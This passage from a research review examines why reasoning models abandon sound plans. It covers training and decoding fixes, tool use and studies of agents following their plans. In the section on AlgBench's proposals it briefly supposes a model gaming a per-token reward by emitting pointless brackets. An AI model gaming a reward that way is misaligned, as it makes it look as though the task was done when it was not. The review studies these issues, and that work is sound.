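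L = −log σ( (β/|w|) log π(w | Q, T) − (β/|l|) log π(l | Q, T) − γ ),

averaged over all the examples. Here π is the probability the model gives to a whole continuation, |w| and |l| are lengths in tokens, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TIP.) In words, the model compares the average log probability per token of the two continuations, and the loss is small only if the preferred one is ahead by a clear margin, which γ sets.

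Suppose β = 2 and γ = 1, the values for the smallest model. If the averages are −0.3 for the preferred text and −0.4 for the rejected text, the expression in brackets is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. If training moves the averages to −0.2 and −0.8, the expression becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.60.

The preferred text is usually much shorter than the rejected text, so dividing by length keeps the difference from distorting the comparison. But it also gives every token in the rejected text the same weight. The comparison starts at the switch, so if the model wrote 5,000 tokens after switching, the word that began the switch accounts for only 1/5,000 of that text's average, and most of the training signal comes from the text after it.

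### What do the training examples teach?

A successful continuation doesn't prove that the abandoned thought was useful, because the model may be able to solve the problem from almost any starting point, including a first paragraph that only restates the question. To find out, the team would have to compare each result with how often the model succeeds with no earlier thought. The method also doesn't seem to require the original response to be wrong, so some examples probably teach the model to reach the same answer in fewer words.

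In the printed example, Qwen3-8B has to find three coefficients, (6, 31, −1). Before training, it seems to find them early, but then checks them by other methods, gets conflicting results and reaches the token limit without giving a final answer. After training, it answers correctly with 4 thoughts instead of 11. This is an improvement, but the original failure looks more like overthinking than an over-shift, because the model already had the answer.

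The method would also miss some clear over-shifts. "Wait" isn't one of the nine phrases, so neither "wait, maybe take the largest coin first" nor the switch in the AlgBench contestant problem would count as marked. The entropy test might not catch them either, because it needs high entropy at the end of the previous piece, and a line of a table usually ends in a digit the model can predict almost perfectly. A version for dynamic programming would need a different way to find switches.

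### How well does it work?

The SteadyThought team compared its method with the three decoding methods that don't need a second model. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | LiveCode (coding) | Average | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 62.1% | 95.6% | 71.8% | 80.23% | 6,122 |
| NOWAIT | 92.8% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 80.3% | 81.10% | 4,762 |
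| SEAL | 92.2% | 58.8% | 95.9% | 83.4% | 82.58% | 5,560 |
| TIP | 92.6% | 58.3% | 95.9% | 81.1% | 81.98% | 6,046 |
| SteadyThought | 93.4% | 64.6% | 95.7% | 83.2% | 84.23% | 4,011 |

SteadyThought raised average accuracy by 4 points and cut tokens by 34.5%. It was the only method that didn't lower accuracy on AIME 2024, although those scores come from eight attempts at 30 problems and could easily be off by a few points. TIP lowered this model's AIME score but raised the scores of the other three models in the comparison.

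Most of the average gain comes from coding. Without LiveCode, the average rises only from 83.0% to 84.6%. All four methods gained at least 8.5 points on LiveCode, including TIP, which hardly changed response length. Perhaps the untreated model's coding score was unusually low for some reason unrelated to switching.

The token limit probably accounts for some of the gains too. The team stopped every response at 14,336 tokens, and Qwen3-8B used an average of 10,895 on AIME 2024, so many responses must have reached or come close to the limit. A method that shortens responses lets more of them finish, even if the reasoning is no better. Under this limit, Qwen3-32B scored 67.1% on AIME 2024 before training and 73.8% after. In the NOWAIT tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens, it scored 81.3% with neither the training nor NOWAIT.

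The token savings are more convincing. They appeared in all four models in the main comparison, and the number of switches fell even on problems the models solved both before and after training. The training used only English text, yet on Chinese exam questions Qwen3-8B wrote 57.6% less while its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.4%. This suggests that the model didn't just learn to avoid certain English words.

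The four methods differed most on other subjects. On three tests of general reasoning, common sense and medicine, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.8% on its own, 74.2% with SteadyThought and 35.5% with SEAL. On the medical questions alone, SEAL lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 24.8%. A steering vector derived from mathematics may not suit these subjects, or the steering strength that worked for other models may have been wrong for Qwen3-8B. Steering also helps some models more than others. *Can We Steer Reasoning Direction by Thinking Intervention?* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 9.4% for the DeepSeek-R1 series but only 1.9% for Qwen3.

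### Persistence and recovery

A model that always keeps to its plan will also keep to a bad one. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, raised accuracy by 7 percentage points by moving models from wrong paths to right ones, whereas TIP discourages switching. The ideal method would discourage switching only when the current plan is sound, but that requires a way to judge the plan.

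The earlier invented example shows what a judge could add. In that example, staying beats switching 90% to 60% when the plan is correct and loses 5% to 40% when it is wrong. Suppose a judge approves 80% of correct plans and 20% of wrong ones, and the model stays with its plan only when the judge approves.

| Policy | Accuracy if 30% of plans are correct | Accuracy if 80% of plans are correct |
|---|---|---|
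| Always stay | 30.5% | 73.0% |
| Always switch | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Follow the judge | 48.3% | 73.8% |

The judge is only slightly better than the best fixed policy in each case, but using it doesn't require knowing in advance how often the plans are correct. A general penalty on switching would help in the second case and do serious harm in the first.

SteadyThought uses no separate judge after training, so the model itself has to learn to tell correct thoughts from wrong ones. To test whether trained models could still recover from a bad start, the team collected responses whose first thought DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged wrong, then had the models continue from that thought. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 23.5% before training to 26.6% after it, and the 1.5B model's rose from 13.2% to 20.3%.

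This is encouraging, because a model that had only learned to persist should have done worse. But the token limit complicates the result again. Qwen3-8B's continuations averaged 9,830 tokens before training and 6,783 after, so the trained model probably finished within the limit more often. It might therefore have scored higher overall even if it had become slower to leave a wrong approach. The team could check this by measuring how often each model leaves the wrong approach, or by repeating the test with a much higher limit.

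In every training example, the preferred response stays with the current thought, because the method discards thoughts that lead to a wrong answer when the model has to continue them. If switching away from a discarded thought leads to a right answer, pairing that response with the failed continuation could teach the model when to switch. In the coin problem, for example, a model might start with the greedy recurrence and then replace it with the correct one.

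### Has anyone tested these methods on tables?

The table shows what each method changes and which tasks researchers have used to test it, including the later tests by the SteadyThought team.

| Method | What it changes | Tasks in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| TIP | Scores of switching words early in a thought | Mathematics, science, coding, general and medical questions |
| NOWAIT | Scores of reflection words throughout the reasoning | The same, plus images and video |
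| SEAL | The model's internal state between thoughts | Mathematics, coding, general and medical questions |
| SmartSwitch | The text, by returning to an abandoned thought | Mathematics |
| SteadyThought | The model itself, through training | Mathematics, coding, general and medical questions |

None of these tests focused on carrying out a table-filling algorithm by hand. Some of the mathematics problems may call for a small table, but the researchers don't report separate results for them. The coding tests may look closer to AlgBench, and some of their problems probably need dynamic programming, but the model only has to write a program that fills in the table. A model could do well on such a test even if it would abandon the same table when it had to write out every entry.

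AlgBench would be an obvious place to test these methods. Researchers could run one of its models on the dynamic programming problems with and without each method, then compare how often it drops a correct plan, completes the table and gets the right answer. They would also need to count execution errors, since a method that suppresses checking could prevent over-shifts but let more wrong entries through.

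### AlgBench's own proposals

Sun and colleagues propose giving higher rewards during training for the predictable tokens that an algorithm needs, and shifting from "problem-centric" to "algorithm-centric" reinforcement learning. They tested neither proposal, and nobody else seems to have tested them either.

"Strategic Over-Shifts" doesn't explain how the token rewards would work. The most literal version would add a small bonus for every necessary digit or bracket, which would be easy to exploit. If a right answer earns 1 and each bracket earns 0.01, a model could gain more from 200 pointless brackets than from solving the problem. A safer version would reward completed steps instead of predictable tokens, by having a program compute the table and rewarding each correct entry only once.

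There is also little to gain from rewarding tokens that the model is already almost certain to write. In basic policy-gradient training, the change in a token's score is proportional to

advantage × (1 − p),

where p is the token's current probability. For a digit with a probability of 99.9%, the second factor is 0.001. For the decision to continue with f(4), at a probability of 90%, it is 0.1, so the same reward has 100 times the effect. If the goal is to keep a model on its plan, it makes more sense to reward the decision to continue than the digits that follow.

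Ordinary training seems to make the digits predictable anyway. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models become confident about execution tokens as training goes on. In one Qwen3-4B model, token entropy stayed almost flat while its strategies kept getting more varied. More variety could give a model more alternatives to switch to, although the study didn't measure over-shifts.

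The closest existing work on rewarding particular tokens looks at those the model is uncertain about instead. *STRIDE* (2026) found that many high-entropy tokens appear about equally often in right and wrong responses, so high entropy may mark important decisions but doesn't show whether those decisions help. Its training method therefore also considers which tokens are more typical of right answers than wrong ones. Low entropy has the same limitation, since a model can be just as certain of the digits in a wrong table as in a correct one.

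Algorithm-centric training is harder to assess because Sun and colleagues say more about its goal, models that understand why a solution works, than about its method. To prevent over-shifts, the training would also have to teach models to finish the table.

Training models on complete runs of many algorithms might help them keep to a plan, since the small Qwen3 models that learned two search methods this way almost never switched between them.

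Sun and colleagues also write that AlgBench is too small for training. It has about 3,100 problems, but SteadyThought needed only 1,051 responses to produce its training examples, so size may not be the main obstacle. A better reason not to train on AlgBench is that it would no longer be a fair test. For many kinds of dynamic programming, a program could generate as many new problems as researchers need and check every table entry. It could supply correct half-filled tables, where the preferred continuation is to finish, and tables built on a wrong recurrence, where it is to start again.

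## Do external tools solve the problem?

Decoding penalties and extra training still leave the model to write out every step of its plan. With an external tool, the model only has to work out the algorithm and write it as a program, and an interpreter (software that runs code) fills in the table. Sun and colleagues suggest tools as an alternative to rewarding predictable tokens, but they told the models not to run code, so AlgBench can't show whether tools help.

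Other studies show that tools make long, exact calculations far more reliable. It is much less clear whether tools stop models from abandoning sound plans, because a model making a series of tool calls still has to decide what to do after each result.

### The coin problem as a program

The coin problem fits into five lines of Python:

```python
coins = [1, 3, 4]
f = [0]
for n in range(1, 7):
    f.append(1 + min(f[n - c] for c in coins if c <= n))
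print(f[6])
```

The fourth line is the recurrence, and the loop applies it to every amount from 1 to 6. The program prints 2, the right answer. To make 6,000 instead of 6, the model would only have to change two numbers.

The idea goes back to 2022, when *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, which Sun and colleagues cite, had language models write their calculations as code for a computer to run. A similar method, PAL (program-aided language models), appeared at about the same time.

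An interpreter removes several possible causes of over-shifts at once. The model no longer writes long runs of digits and brackets, so they can't disrupt its reasoning. The interpreter doesn't make arithmetic slips, so the model can't mistake one for a flaw in the recurrence. The table also no longer has to fit into the model's output. The largest table for choosing 4 of 20 people is far too long for a model to write out, but an ordinary computer can compute it in seconds, so its length is no longer a good reason to abandon it.

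Other failures remain, as these invented examples show.

| What goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The recurrence | The program always uses the largest coin that fits | Prints 3 |
| The input | The model enters the coins as 1 and 4 | Prints 3 |
| The code | The loop stops at 5, so `f[6]` doesn't exist | Error message |
| The approach | After that error, the model drops the table and writes a greedy program | Prints 3 |

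Only the last of these is an over-shift. It should be rarer with code than in a handwritten table, because the model has fewer chances to switch. If the model has a 1% chance of switching at each line, the chance of at least one switch is 47% in a 64-line table but about 6% in five lines of code and one line of output.

### Is it the code or the interpreter that helps?

When a model uses a tool, it usually writes code instead of ordinary language, and a computer runs the code. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two changes on a benchmark of 40 algorithmic tasks. They compared reasoning in ordinary language, code run by an interpreter, and code whose result the model had to work out itself.

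Running the code raised accuracy by 31.6 percentage points over ordinary reasoning. When the model simulated the code instead, accuracy rose by a negligible 0.15 points, so the improvement came from the interpreter. When another language model turned the code back into ordinary reasoning, this reasoning did about as well as the original.

A model simulating its own code, much like a model on AlgBench, has a complete procedure and must carry it out. It can make slips or abandon the procedure, and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. Some of the 31.6 points could therefore come from over-shifts, but how many is unknown.

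### The Tower of Hanoi with tools

The 2025 dispute over the Tower of Hanoi produced a small experiment of the same kind. Shojaee and colleagues had asked models for every move, and the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. In his reply, Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Several models wrote one accurately in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the program is a common textbook exercise, but the result suggests that models could state an algorithm that they couldn't carry out move by move.

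*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* tested a different kind of tool, which let the model move one disk per call and then showed it the new position. This neither prevented nor delayed the collapse in accuracy. The tool kept track of the disks, but the model still had to choose every move in the long procedure.

### *The Deterministic Horizon*

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the most detailed case for tools. They argue that the way language models process text limits how many exact steps they can do in a row, and that longer reasoning can't overcome this.

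In the main task, the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps it needs, from 1 to 60. Turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 has a depth of 2, because the 3 must move past both of the other items. Repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order always works, so a model that has learned this method has a complete plan from the start.

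Four more artificial tasks involve simple state machines, chains of arithmetic, logic circuits and variables in short programs. Another three use software bugs, website navigation and database queries from existing benchmarks.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the accuracy of five of them on swapping puzzles deeper than 20.

| Model | No help | Told the number of swaps | Encouraged to reason longer | With a solver |
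|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 19.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 29.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 93.1% |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 94.2% |

Across all 12 models, accuracy was 17–42% without the solver and 76–94% with it. The gap was similar on the other tasks. On software bugs, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.6% without a tool and 91.2% with one.

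The solver is a ready-made program and the prompt gave the exact command for calling it, so the models didn't have to find an algorithm or write any code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results an upper bound on what tools can do. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in formatting the request or copying the solution. With the solver, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% on puzzles of up to 10 swaps to 82% on those above 50, perhaps because longer solutions are harder to copy. The coin program prints a single number, so copying should matter less there.

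### Does attention set the limit?

The "horizon" in the title is the depth at which a model's accuracy without tools falls to 50%. For the 12 models, it was between 19 and 31 swaps.

To write each step, a model has to retrieve the current order of the items from its earlier text, which it does through attention. Guo and colleagues propose that attention spreads more thinly as the trace grows, so that every step is riskier than the one before. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of an error at step d as 0.02 + 0.001d. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about

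exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²).

The chance of making no errors falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35 steps. To keep the chance at 95%, the model could do only two steps.

The proposed limit is on what the model can retrieve at each step, not on how much information attention can handle in total. The researchers roughly estimate that a single attention layer in a model of GPT-4o's size could distinguish about 18,000 bits of information, while specifying the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits.

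The evidence for this mechanism is weak. In five models, attention was more spread out where accuracy was lower, with correlations from −0.68 to −0.74, but attention spread and accuracy both change as a trace gets longer, so some correlation is to be expected. The researchers calculate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They also cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and its horizon hardly changed. They conclude that window size doesn't set the limit, but the model's traces averaged about 1,400 tokens, so the smaller window usually still held the whole trace.

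Even if the mechanism is right, 19–31 steps isn't a general limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-5 could add up the values of more than 2,000 words with 80% accuracy. The horizon may also be a poor way to rank models. Llama-3.3-70B had a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 swaps against 22) but lower average accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 (24.6% against 28.3%). Both results can be right only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply after 28 swaps.

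### How do its predictions differ from rival accounts?

Guo and colleagues compare their explanation, that attention is the limit, with the idea that models could do the steps but prefer to reason for the wrong length of time. They argue that if the problem were this preference, encouraging a model to reason longer should raise accuracy by more than 10 points, and training it on solutions of the ideal length should raise it by at least 5. If attention is the limit, the gains should be below 2 and 3 points, respectively. The actual gains were about 0.8 and 0.9 points.

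The evidence for the attention account is weaker than it looks, because Guo and colleagues chose the thresholds for the rival account themselves. Telling the models the right number of swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, which would meet the threshold they set for training. They tested training on only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training raised accuracy by 0.9 points on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, but by 6.2 points on puzzles of up to 10.

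Neither account is about over-shifts. The researchers classified 2,847 failed traces and most often found that the model had lost track of an item's position (35%), carried out a swap incorrectly (27%) or declared success too early (21%). The rest went in circles or contained impossible states. The classification had no category for abandoning a sound method. The prompt also required a fixed format with one step per line, which left little room for a model to write "wait, maybe there is a better solution". The study is good evidence that a suitable tool prevents execution errors, but it doesn't show that tools prevent over-shifts.

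### Tools can also lower accuracy

Tools are much less reliable on ordinary mathematics and science questions. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou and colleagues compared three models' answers with and without tool-running harnesses. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on all five question-answering tests, but one of them raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on all five.

Without tools, Qwen answered 159 of 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. With each harness, it correctly answered 8–13 questions that it had previously missed, but missed 18–36 that it had previously got right. In another test, Kimi-K2.6's score on the 2026 AIME rose from 104 to 116 correct out of 120 attempts after researchers removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from one harness.

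These results don't contradict Guo and colleagues' findings. Most of the questions probably don't need hundreds of exact steps, so an interpreter helps less, while the extra instructions and tool calls give the model more chances to make mistakes.

### Do agents follow the plans they are given?

If tools do the calculation, the remaining danger is that an agent changes its approach between tool calls. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real software bugs. The agent used one of four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. Its standard instructions gave a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change.

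The researchers scored each run by

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share that it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity is 1 if the agent did nothing outside the plan, and falls as the agent adds other kinds of phase. An agent that finds the code and changes it without testing has a coverage and order of 0.5 and a fidelity of 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

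Devstral-small usually followed the four phases in order, though it added extra phases. The other three models often skipped the test that reproduces the bug. On a harder set of 31 bugs, compliance was 13% lower on average.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more in successful runs than in failed ones, but the other two models did not. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in its failed runs, though this could be chance. It tended to skip the test on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones, which it was also more likely to get wrong. Difficulty can therefore make following a plan look harmful, just as it can make switching look harmful.

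Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models. But each model fixed some bugs only without the plan, 4 to 16 per model after the researchers allowed for chance. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The model may also have seen some of the solutions in training, but in these cases skipping a planned step seems to have been the better choice.

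Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but clearly raised compliance with the plan for only one, DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may therefore have helped for some other reason, such as keeping the agent's attention on the bug.

The compliance score would miss many over-shifts. An agent could find the right fix, drop it for a worse one and still score 1, because both attempts belong to the phase of changing the code.

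### Do agents follow their own plans?

In an over-shift, the model abandons a plan that it wrote itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time, with the plan still in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the scorable steps in the stated order, allowing any number of extra actions in between.

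The agents kept to their plans in 12–45% of runs on household tasks in a simulated home, web browsing tasks and software bugs. (The abstract gives 22–45%, but one model kept to its plans in only 12% of runs on software bugs.) On a second set of web tasks, the agents did so in 42–68% of runs.

Longer plans fared worse. The table shows the share of runs that kept to the plan on the first set of web tasks, Mind2Web.

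| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 4 | 73% | 62% | 70% |
| 4–5 | 39% | 32% | 25% |
| 6–7 | 31% | 18% | 13% |
| 8–10 | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| More than 10 | 6% | 4% | 11% |

Agents could complete fewer long plans even if they are just as reliable at each step. If DeepSeek had an 81% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would complete about 39% of plans with 4.5 steps, 25% with 6.5 and 15% with 9, which is fairly close to the table.

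The percentages are rough, because it's hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan. On 100 runs of the household tasks, the program's agreement with two human reviewers was low (κ = 0.31 and 0.34), and agreement between the reviewers was barely higher (κ = 0.35). The measure is also strict, since an agent that skips one unnecessary step counts as having left its plan.

Oota and colleagues then let a program decide which step came next. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. But the 92% comes from a version that tried several plans and chose the most promising result, so the agent also had more attempts. A version that followed a single fixed plan reached 56%.

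Another version, which let the model revise the rest of its plan after each step, reached 63%. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, revising the plan did better in seven and keeping a fixed plan did better in five. These results give no evidence that agents should always keep to their first plan.

The study also doesn't show which of the abandoned plans were correct. An LLM judge rated the plans for the household tasks, but its ratings hardly predicted success, with correlations of 0.18 at most. Agents with tools often depart from their plans, but how often they abandon a correct one is unknown.

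### Could training make agents switch after a tool result?

The moment after a tool result is a natural place for an agent to change its approach. According to Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, this is where a model's uncertainty is highest. Their training method gives extra weight to the most uncertain tokens there, to encourage exploration:

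new advantage = advantage × (1 + a × h),

where h measures how far a token's entropy is above average and a sets the strength of the effect.

If a = 0.1 and h = 2, the advantage of a token in a right response rises from 1.73 to 2.08, and that of a token in a wrong response falls from −0.58 to −0.70. So if the model writes "wait" after a tool result and changes its plan, training reinforces the change more strongly when the answer is right and discourages it more strongly when the answer is wrong. This needn't cause over-shifts, but like other rewards based on the final answer, it can't distinguish a good decision to switch from a lucky one.

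### How much of the problem remains in ordinary use?

Leading models now routinely run code, so they will often solve a large dynamic programming problem by running a program. This should make the over-shift that Sun and colleagues describe much rarer, because the model doesn't have to fill in a long table itself. Nobody seems to have counted over-shifts in leading models with tools, and the studies of plan-following mostly tested agents that used smaller or older models.

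Strategic over-shifts should be easier to count when models write programs than when they fill in tables by hand. Researchers could give models an interpreter for AlgBench's dynamic programming problems and save every program the models write. If a model replaced one program with another, the researchers could run the abandoned one. A correct answer within a reasonable time would be good evidence that the model had dropped a plan that would have worked.

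The original problem still matters where a model has no interpreter, as in some apps and in tests that forbid code. It can also matter when a calculation looks too short to need a tool. Even on puzzles of up to 10 swaps, GPT-4o got about one in eight wrong without the solver. Newer models should do better, but they still have to identify which calculations are long enough to go wrong.

Some procedures also have steps that ordinary code can't carry out. Suppose a model has to apply the same ten criteria to 200 job applications. Judging each application requires understanding language, and a model working through them all in one long trace could drop the criteria halfway and start ranking by general impression. A program could instead call the model separately for each application, much as Pushkin and Abbé did for each move in Checkers Jumping. The model could still misjudge an application,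 but it couldn't change the procedure for the rest.
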